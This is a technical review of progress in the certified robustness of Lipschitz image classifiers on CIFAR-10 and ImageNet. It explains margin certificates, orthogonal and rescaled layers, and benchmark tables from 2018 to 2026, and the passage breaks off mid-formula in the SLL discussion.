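# Progress in the certified accuracy of Lipschitz classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

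## What does the certified accuracy of a Lipschitz classifier measure?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A Lipschitz classifier is a neural network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, the Lipschitz constant, as the picture changes. This rate and the top score's lead over the others give a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the prediction, and running the network once is enough to prove this. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof covers every change up to a chosen size. Since 2018 researchers have used it to compare Lipschitz classifiers, mainly on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

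### Attacks and proofs

A proof is needed because small changes to an image can make an ordinary network mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a different label. They measured a change by its Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise can't replace this search because it is much less effective at causing errors. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while a network still classified half the digits correctly after noise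 with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

The images within ℓ2 distance ε of a given image form a ball of radius ε, and a network is robust at that image if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. An attack searches the ball for a counterexample. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that image, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might succeed, and better searches have often been found. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, proved inadequate soon after acceptance.

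A proof of robustness has to cover every point of the ball. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. The known exact methods are therefore impractical on networks of useful size. Lipschitz classifiers instead use a test that needs less computation and is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. It can fail to certify a robust prediction but, barring computational errors, won't certify one that isn't robust.

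### The margin certificate

Write F(x) for the list of scores at image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Write M for the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. How long must δ be before it can wipe out the margin? Tsuzuku and colleagues gave the answer, and the argument is short. A change of length ε moves the list of scores by at most Lε. Suppose the correct score falls by a while some rival's score rises by b. These are two coordinates of one movement, so a² + b² can be at most (Lε)². The rival gains a + b, and under that constraint a + b is largest when the two are equal, at Lε/√2 each. The total gain is then √2·L·ε. Every rival starts at least M behind, so none can catch up as long as √2·L·ε stays below M. The prediction therefore holds for all changes shorter than

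M / (√2 · L).

The √2 is there because one score can rise while another falls, but L limits their combined change. If we instead bounded each score separately by L, both could change by the full amount, and the radius would be M/(2L), about 29% smaller. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduces its method with separate bounds, then tightens it by bounding the difference between two scores directly.

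If a network with L = 1 gives the correct class a score of 1.2 and the runner-up 0.9, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/√2, about 0.212. The image therefore counts as certified at the usual test radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), but not at 72/255 (about 0.282). The margin is too small to rule out a successful attack at 72/255, though such an attack may not exist.

The margin alone gives no information about robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 3 but also raises L to 10, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues plot an example around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

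L is the steepest slope over all possible inputs, most of which look like static. The steepest slope near the actual image would give a larger radius, but it has to be computed afresh for each image, whereas the global constant is computed only once, after training. Leino and colleagues also proved that, in principle, the global constant can certify just as much. If a classifier's local slopes certify a finite set of images at radius ε, then another classifier exists that gives them the same labels and certifies all of them at that radius with its global constant. Their construction uses the fact that certified images with different labels must lie more than 2ε apart, which leaves room for a function that rises at a constant rate with distance from the class boundary. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function, or that the function will do well on new images.

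### Why the constant is a product, and why that hurts

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Bounding it is easy, though, because a network is a chain of layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence stretch them by at most L₁·L₂, and so on down the chain:

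L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

For a linear layer, including a convolution, the factor is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For ReLU it is 1. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the branches' constants are also added.

This product is a valid upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but the pair returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row also return the input unchanged, but the bound is 4¹⁰, just over a million. The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so it shrinks by the same factor.

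Real networks behave similarly. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) multiplied the layer constants of two ImageNet networks in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*. For the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, the product is about 2,510, while the steepest local slope they found around 500 sample images was 1.44. For GoogLeNet, which has 21 layers by their count, the product is 9.67 × 10¹², although no single layer has a constant above 7.7. They give two reasons for the gap. The direction that a layer stretches most is usually one that the previous layer never produces, and ReLU and pooling tend to pull points together. Both can happen again at each extra layer.

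Including the Lipschitz bound in the training objective can make it much tighter. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the product bound with the steepest slope they could find in a small network. The bound was 39.9 times as large as that slope after ordinary training, and 1.42 times as large after training with the bound in the loss. The bound is still somewhat loose after such training. In the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the steepest slope that a search could find was about 70% of the bound. They calculate that if this slope were the true Lipschitz constant and could be proven so, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64% without any change to the network.

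The more common design gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. This bound can still be loose, because a layer that cannot stretch differences can still shrink them, and the shrinkage compounds. If each of twenty layers passes on nine tenths of a difference between two inputs, only 12% of it reaches the output. The bound is still 1, but the real slope is far lower, and the network cannot build up the margins that the bound would allow. The gradient, the signal that training sends backwards through the layers, shrinks in the same way. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) treats this shrinkage as the central obstacle.

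The solution is to use layers that preserve length. An orthogonal layer has all its singular values equal to 1, so it has no direction of greatest stretch that could fail to line up with the next layer's. A chain of orthogonal layers is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact. But a chain of linear layers is still linear, so the network also needs nonlinear activations between them. ReLU is a poor choice because it can shorten vectors. For example, it turns (−3, 4), which has length 5, into (0, 4), which has length 4. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered single-output networks whose weight matrices never stretch a vector and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, act on one value at a time and never decrease. They showed that if the slope of such a network is 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear and so cannot represent even the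 absolute value function.

Their replacement sorts values in small groups. The version for pairs, MinMax, turns (−3, 4) into (4, −3), which keeps the vector's length at 5. The operation is nonlinear because the input determines which values are swapped. MinMax folds space without flattening it, so two different inputs, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can have the same output. Anil and colleagues also proved that requiring orthogonality doesn't exclude any function of slope 1 that these networks can compute, since one can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

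### Clean, certified and attacked

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share for which the margin exceeds √2·L·ε. The margin is relative to the true label, so a wrong prediction never counts, even if it is stable. The certificate itself concerns only stability. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network that is confidently wrong about an image also gets a certificate there, and distinguishing this from a correct prediction requires the true label. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy (ties aside), and it never increases as the radius grows. Papers also call certified accuracy CRA (certified robust accuracy) or VRA (verified-robust accuracy).

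Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change the label by perturbing the image within the ball. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the network of Leino and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, an accuracy under attack of 69.2% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%. The gap between the last two figures is the 10.8% of images on which the attack failed but the margin was too small to prove that every attack within the ball would fail. The ordinary network in the same comparison had a clean accuracy of 85.7%, an accuracy under attack of 31.9% and a certified accuracy of zero. Some of its predictions may well have been robust, but its Lipschitz bound was too large for any margin to prove it.

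The certificates are also fast to compute. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours on the same set. Randomized smoothing certifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### The datasets and the radius

CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet that these papers use has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Researchers test on its 50,000 validation images, usually cropped to 224×224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image a list of 150,528. At an accuracy of around 65%, the sampling error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test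 images is roughly half a percentage point, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of a better method.

The usual radius on both datasets is 36/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 often also report results at 72/255 and 108/255. For a network with L = 1, these three radii require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

The radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), in which Wong, Schmidt and colleagues also certified against changes of up to 2/255 in every value of the image. They wanted the ball in their ℓ2 experiments to have about the same volume, so they multiplied 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the number of input values. With d = 3,072, this gives about 62.5/255. It gives 36/255 only with d = 1,024, which is the number of pixels in the image and ignores the three colours. The smaller figure remained in use, and by 2021 Leino and colleagues described it as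 the common choice.

The two threats would not be interchangeable even if their regions had equal volume. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that two such regions of equal volume hardly overlap in high dimensions. At the dimension of CIFAR images, the shared fraction is below 10⁻⁵⁷⁸. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 111/255, about three times the customary radius of 36/255, so a certificate at that radius does not cover it.

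A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker shift a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over a 32×32 image, each value shifts by about 0.65/255, which is less than one step of the scale on which image files store colour. Over a 224×224 image, each value shifts by about 0.09/255. A stored image can change only in whole steps, and the radius allows a one-step change to at most 1,296 values, which is 42% of a CIFAR-10 image but under 1% of an ImageNet one. If rounding errors are uniform, rounding every value to the nearest whole step moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 16/255, well within the radius. It moves a 224×224 image by about 112/255, three times the radius at which ImageNet classifiers are usually certified.

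## How have the best certified and clean accuracies changed since 2018?

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at the usual radius of 36/255 rose from 58.3% in 2019 to 81.7% in January 2026. The clean accuracy of the networks that achieved these results rose from 75.1% to 92.7%. On ImageNet, the first Lipschitz classifier to give certificates certified 35.0% of the validation images in 2023, and a network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% in 2026. Progress at larger radii has been much slower. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, one network certified 49.0% of the test images in 2022, and the best figure from 2026 is 55.8%.

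### The first certificates

Before 2018, global Lipschitz bounds were almost useless as certificates. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that, even for small networks, the bounds certified only changes far smaller than one step of the colour scale used in image files. By including the bound in training, they certified a small network against changes large enough to see.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, from the same year, certifies 63.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a different kind of change, in which an attacker may change every value of the image by up to 2/255. The best earlier result was about 20%. The method bounds the effect of an attack by solving a related optimization problem and doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. Part of the gain came from running several networks in a cascade, which lowered clean accuracy. The method did not yet scale to ImageNet.

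The certificate behind the 63.6% figure guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, one eighteenth of the usual 36/255, because an attacker who puts the whole change into a single colour value reaches the certificate's limit at that length. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with certified accuracies at 36/255, where 63.6% would have been competitive until 2022.

The earliest result at radius 36/255 in later papers' comparison tables is from 2019, for BCOP, the orthogonal convolution of Li and colleagues. Their network, with about two million parameters, classified 75.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certified 58.3% at that radius.

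### CIFAR-10

Four papers set the later records. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, a residual network whose blocks have Lipschitz constants that are easy to bound tightly. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) added large orthogonal dense layers and made better use of generated images, producing CHORD LiResNet. Lai and colleagues followed with BRONet, which uses a new orthogonal convolution. The most recent paper, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), introduced a network of the same name that has no convolutions. All of these networks except BRONet come from one group at Carnegie Mellon University.

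Most of the older names in the table refer to types of layer. BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT are ways to build orthogonal convolutions. CPL, AOL and SLL are layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 but that need not be exactly orthogonal. GloRo, from Leino and colleagues, instead penalizes a large Lipschitz bound during training, and Local-Lip bounds the Lipschitz constant near each image.

Accuracies are percentages, and a dash means the source papers give no figure. Years are of conference publication (release for LipNeXt), so some are a year later than the paper's first version.

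| Year | Model | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BCOP | 2 | no | 75.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| 2021 | GloRo | 2 | no | 77.0 | 58.4 or 60.0 | – | – |
| 2021 | Local-Lip | 2 | no | 77.4 | 60.7 | 39.0 | 20.4 |
| 2021 | Cayley Large | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| 2022 | SOC-20, improved | 27 | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
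| 2022 | CPL XL | 236 | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | AOL Large | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| 2022 | LOT-20 | 18 | no | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| 2022 | SOC-20+CRC | 40 | no | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 236 | no | 73.3 | 65.8 or 64.8 | 58.4 or 55.7 | 51.3 or 47.1 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 49 | no | 81.3 | 66.9 | – | – |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 49 | yes | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – |
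| 2024 | CHORD LiResNet | 83 | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| 2025 | CHORD LiResNet, rerun | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
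| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

From 2019 to 2022, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about eight points, to 66.5%. Clean accuracy rose less, with the best network of 2022 only four points above BCOP. Larger networks didn't always rank higher in these years. SOC-20+CRC's certified accuracy was two points higher than CPL XL's, with about a sixth of the parameters.

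Lai and colleagues include SOC-20+CRC in their comparison, but the main comparison tables of the LiResNet, CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers omit it. This makes SLL look like the record holder before LiResNet, and LiResNet's certified accuracy of 66.9% look like a lead of 1.1 points. LiResNet's lead over SOC-20+CRC is 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error of the test set. LiResNet clearly stood out in 2023 for its clean accuracy of 81.3% and for the further gain from adding generated images to its training set.

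The largest jump between successive records came next, when CHORD LiResNet raised the record from 70.1% to 78.1%. The trained networks that Hu, Zou and colleagues released match the paper's reported accuracies at all three radii. The same model trained only on real images certifies just under 70%, so most of the jump depends on generated images.

In 2025, BRONet led CHORD LiResNet by only 0.2 points with generated images and 0.8 without. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had a larger lead over BRONet, at 2.6 points without generated images and 0.9 with them. Doubling LipNeXt's size added another 2.5 points.

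Certified accuracy can rise because a network labels more images correctly or because it certifies a larger share of those it labels correctly. At radius 36/255, BCOP certified 78% of its correct predictions, LiResNet 82% and CHORD LiResNet 90%. The share fell to 88% for the largest LipNeXt, so the whole gain in certified accuracy since CHORD LiResNet has come from labeling more images correctly. Clean accuracy rose by 5.7 points and certified accuracy by 3.6, so the gap between them widened from 8.9 points to 11.0.

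### ImageNet

The last column of the ImageNet table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 1, which is about seven times the usual radius and is common in work on randomized smoothing. These results come from separate networks trained for that radius, so their clean accuracies appear in brackets.

| Year | Model | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 (clean) |
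|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 86 or 51 | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – | 14.2 (18.8) |
| 2024 | CHORD LiResNet | 83 | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | CHORD LiResNet, rerun | 98 | no | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 | – |
| 2025 | CHORD LiResNet, rerun | – | yes | 50.9 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 18.9 | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
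| 2026 | LipNeXt | about 1,000 | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | 21.1 (40.2) |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | about 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | 22.4 (41.0) |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 6.2 points in three years. Over the same period, the best CIFAR-10 figure rose by 11.6 points from that of LiResNet with generated images.

LipNeXt's lead depends on which model it is compared with. Hu and colleagues report a lead of 3 points at this radius, which is roughly the gap to BRONet trained without generated images (37.6%). BRONet trained with generated images had already reached 40.7%, only half a point below LipNeXt. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve, but it also has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet.

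LipNeXt's advantage is much clearer in clean accuracy. It labels 57.0% of the images correctly, 4.7 points more than the better BRONet. Its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only slightly higher, because it certifies 72% of its correct predictions and BRONet certifies 78%. Certified accuracy rose more at radius 1, from 14.2% for LiResNet to 22.4%, and the clean accuracy of the networks trained for that radius more than doubled.

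### Slower progress at larger radii

AOL is the best starting point for comparing progress across radii, because in 2022 its certified accuracy was near the top at 36/255 and far ahead at 108/255. The largest LipNeXt model, from 2026, has a certified accuracy 17.7 points higher than AOL's at 36/255, 12.2 points higher at 72/255 and 6.8 points higher at 108/255.

Unlike AOL, LipNeXt was trained with generated images. When it is trained without them, its best certified accuracy at each radius is 9.2 points above AOL's at 36/255 and 2.8 points above at 72/255, but 3.1 points below at 108/255. By this measure, certified accuracy at 108/255 has not improved since 2022.

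The reason is that the models' margins are distributed differently across the test images. AOL's accuracy falls by about 7.5 points with each further 36/255 of radius, from 71.6% clean to 49.0% at 108/255. The largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy 21 points higher but loses 11 to 13 points per step. AOL gives many of its correct predictions a large margin but labels fewer images correctly. Hu and colleagues also note that AOL's lead at 108/255 comes with a substantial loss of clean accuracy and of certified accuracy at the smaller radii.

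A larger network doesn't necessarily help at every radius. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses they saw with larger networks to overfitting on a small dataset, and generated images largely remove the problem. With them, the 512-million-parameter network has the highest figure in every column of the CIFAR-10 table.

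The results at larger radii also depend on the target radius used in the loss function. A higher target favours large margins over clean accuracy. For LiResNet, Hu and colleagues raised the target during training to 72/255, twice the test radius. Lai and colleagues set theirs at 108/255 on CIFAR-10.

The CHORD LiResNet paper shows how much this choice can matter. To compare their model with randomized smoothing, Hu and colleagues report it at four radii with differing clean accuracies:

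| Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0 | 69.5 |
| 0.5 | 74.3 | 52.2 |
| 0.75 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 35.1 |

The version with 87.0% clean accuracy certifies 53.5% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). It loses roughly 13 points for each further 36/255, so it would certify about 46% at a radius of 0.5. The version reported for 0.5 certifies 52.2%, about six points more, but its clean accuracy is almost 13 points lower. A network tuned for 36/255 therefore probably certifies less at 108/255 than the same design could if it were tuned for the larger radius. AOL's long lead at 108/255 reflects a choice about margins as well as the quality of its layers.

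### Conflicting figures for the same model

Several models have more than one published result, and in some cases the choice decides which model holds a record.

The GloRo and CHORD LiResNet papers report a certified accuracy of 58.4% for GloRo, but the LiResNet paper reports 60.0%. All three report a clean accuracy of 77.0% and have Leino and Fredrikson as authors. The lower figure is safer because of other results in the LiResNet paper. Hu and colleagues also trained wider GloRo networks, which certified 58.8% and 59.2%, and they attribute the improvement over the originally reported results to the extra width. Those accuracies are higher than 58.4% but lower than 60.0%.

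Papers disagree about SLL's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CHORD LiResNet paper lists 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% for the three radii, while the BRONet and LipNeXt papers list 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%. All three papers list a clean accuracy of 73.3%. The differences seem more likely to come from two versions of the experiment than from a copying error, because they affect all three certified figures. The results for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, also differ, including the clean accuracies, which are 46.5% and 47.8%. The papers that quote these figures don't establish which are right.

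If the higher set of figures is correct, SLL rather than AOL has the best result at 108/255 without generated images. The best accuracy at that radius would then have risen only 4.5 points since 2023, even with generated images and a network twice the size. If the lower set is correct, SLL reaches 47.1%, which is second to AOL but still above LipNeXt's 45.9% without generated images. Hu and colleagues name only AOL as an exception to LipNeXt's lead, but SLL is also an exception by the figures in their own table.

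Papers report different accuracies for LiResNet because the name covers two models. The original paper's 66.9% is for a network with 49 million parameters, while the 69.8% in later papers is for CHORD LiResNet, which has 83 million. Lai and colleagues got 69.8% by retraining CHORD LiResNet without generated images, for a fair comparison with BRONet, and averaging three runs. Hu and colleagues had earlier measured 69.2% for the same model trained only on real images. The right baseline for BRONet is 69.8%, which it beats by 0.8 points, compared with 3.7 points over the original LiResNet.

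Reported parameter counts also differ. Hu and colleagues gave 86 million parameters for the first ImageNet network in the LiResNet paper, but the LipNeXt paper lists 51 million with the same accuracies. This makes estimates of how accuracy grows with network size less certain, at least for the smaller ImageNet networks.

The results usually listed for SOC, 62.6%, 48.7% and 36.0%, come from *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), which combined the SOC layer with a new activation and an extra loss term that rewards large margins. The CHORD LiResNet and LipNeXt papers cite the earlier paper on the layer itself for these numbers, so their tables credit the layer alone for the combined result. The LiResNet paper gives a different figure, 63.0%, for a 20-layer network, but this and its clean accuracy of 76.4% match the 15-layer network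 of Singla and colleagues.

With the standard MinMax activation and no extra loss term, Singla and colleagues measured certified accuracies of 61.9%, 45.8% and 31.1% for the 20-layer network. The two additions thus raised certified accuracy by less than one point at 36/255 but by about five points at 108/255. They also change the ranking at 108/255, where the plain SOC network is one point behind Cayley Large and the improved network is 3.9 points ahead.

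## How much did better ways of enforcing the Lipschitz bound add?

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose by twenty points between BCOP in 2019 and BRONet in 2025. Better ways of enforcing the Lipschitz bound account for at most about five of those points, and more likely two or three. Researchers proposed new layers almost every year, and many set a record, but the record-setting models usually also had a larger network or a different training recipe. When later studies trained the layers under equal conditions, the differences shrank. In one comparison, a norm penalty from 2021 scored 0.2 points below the newest layer.

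### Penalizing layer norms

Keeping a network's Lipschitz bound small during training requires measuring each layer's largest singular value. GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, does this with the power method, which starts with a random vector v, applies the layer's matrix W and then its transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round amplifies the part of v that lies along the direction W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction and the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value. For a convolutional layer, these steps use the convolution and its transpose, without constructing the full matrix.

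GloRo then gives the network one extra class, ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If j is the predicted class and Kᵢ bounds how fast the score yᵢ can change, the score of the extra class is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε].

The added term covers the case where a rival's score rises and the predicted class's score falls as fast as the bounds permit. If the predicted class scores higher than ⊥, no change of length ε can alter the prediction. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, an ordinary classification loss penalizes every image that the network gets right but can't certify. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or shrinking the layer norms.

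GloRo saves time and memory during training by not computing a separate bound for each image, but it doesn't force any layer to preserve length.

### Orthogonal convolutions

The simplest way to force a layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value. This leaves the other singular values below 1, and Li and colleagues note that they tend to vanish during training, which reduces the network's expressive power. They also describe rearranging a convolution's kernel, the small block of weights that slides across the image, into a matrix and constraining that matrix. This bounds the convolution's Lipschitz constant only up to a constant factor, so the network ends up less steep than the limit allows. Clipping every singular value of the convolution itself would be tighter, but takes too many computationally heavy iterations in a large network.

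For an ordinary matrix A, orthogonality is easy to reach. Björck's iteration replaces A by

A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

where I is the identity matrix. This turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Brau and colleagues point out that one such step equals a gradient step, with a suitable step size, on the penalty ‖AᵀA − I‖², which earlier networks had added to the loss to encourage orthogonality. A few penalty steps leave the matrix only close to orthogonal, whereas a layer that runs the iteration to convergence gets an orthogonal matrix every time.

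A convolution is harder, because it has to be orthogonal as a whole while its kernel stays small. BCOP, the layer of Li and colleagues, builds such kernels from projections. Each pixel has a vector with one value per channel. A projection P keeps the part of this vector that lies in some subspace, and I − P keeps the remainder. The two-pixel kernel [P, I − P] leaves the first part where it is and moves the second part to the neighbouring pixel. The two parts are perpendicular and moving them doesn't change their lengths, so the total length stays the same. BCOP chains these steps horizontally and vertically, K − 1 times each for a K×K kernel, and also applies one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels.

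Gradient descent has trouble with this construction because a projection onto a plane can't turn gradually into a projection onto a line. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form many separate pieces, and training can't leave the piece in which it starts. Li and colleagues proved that 2×2 kernels with n channels form at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, which is 8,450 for 64 channels. They therefore made every projection keep exactly half the dimensions. With this restriction, a layer with twice as many channels can reproduce every convolution the original construction could produce, but it needs four times as many parameters.

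In *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), Singla and Feizi list this parameter cost among BCOP's defects. BCOP also can't represent every orthogonal convolution, it requires 2K − 1 matrices to stay orthogonal throughout training, and it gives no guarantee on how far an error in a projection affects the finished kernel. Their own layer, SOC, starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, which is one that satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix V supplies one, namely V − Vᵀ. The eigenvalues of A are imaginary numbers iθ, and the matrix exponential turns them into e^(iθ), which all have size 1. The matrix exp(A) is therefore orthogonal. For a convolution with a skew-symmetric kernel L, the exponential is the series

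exp(L)(x) = x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2! + (L⋆L⋆L⋆x)/3! + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. SOC computes five terms during training and twelve afterwards, so it is orthogonal only up to a truncation error. Each layer also has to run several convolutions, even when training is over.

The Cayley layer of Trockman and Kolter, also from 2021, replaces the series with a closed formula:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

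The Cayley transform turns the eigenvalue iθ into (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ), which has size 1. It requires inverting a convolution, and the inverse generally has no small kernel. Trockman and Kolter therefore work in the Fourier domain, where an image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges acts on each frequency separately, as a small matrix that mixes the channels. If all these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. The layer has to invert one matrix per frequency at every training step, and the number of frequencies grows with the number of pixels.

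LOT, a layer by Xu, Li and Li from 2022, also works in the Fourier domain but uses

W = V(VᵀV)^(−1/2).

This formula sets every singular value of V to 1 and keeps its singular vectors unchanged. The inverse square root has to be computed iteratively, and LOT runs ten steps of Newton's method in every pass, which uses a lot of memory.

These formulas also work for dense layers, where every input value can affect every output value, and don't need the Fourier transform there. For the dense layers of CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues chose a formula that is about twice as fast as the Cayley formula. They use the Cholesky decomposition to write VVᵀ as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and set W = L⁻¹V. This gives the same matrix as the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the rows perpendicular one after another. A CHORD layer orthogonalizes I + V instead of V, so it stays close to the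 identity while V is small. Hu and colleagues expected this to make long stacks of such layers easier to train.

### Rescaled and residual layers

Exact orthogonality is expensive, and several groups settled for a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed AOL, which multiplies a free matrix P by a diagonal matrix D with entries

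Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of PᵀP measure how much the columns of P overlap. Suppose P has two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6. Each row of PᵀP then sums to 1.6, and AOL divides both columns by √1.6. The singular values of P, about 1.26 and 0.63, become 1 and 0.5. If the columns were perpendicular, both would be 1. Overlap therefore makes the layer's slope smaller than the bound permits in some directions, but in practice training brings the matrices close to orthogonal. AOL works for dense and convolutional layers with any loss function or optimizer, and after training an AOL layer needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

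CPL, the convex potential layer, builds the activation σ into the layer. Meunier and colleagues introduced it in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021):

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is usually ReLU, and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, estimated with the power method. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so the subtracted term has slopes between 0 and 2, and the whole layer has slopes between −1 and 1. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The leading x is a skip connection, a path that carries the input past the weights unchanged.

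CPL divides by a single number, so one large singular value weakens the layer in every other direction. SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) by Araujo and colleagues, combines CPL's form with AOL's rescaling. It replaces ‖W‖² with a separate divisor for each row of W:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ,

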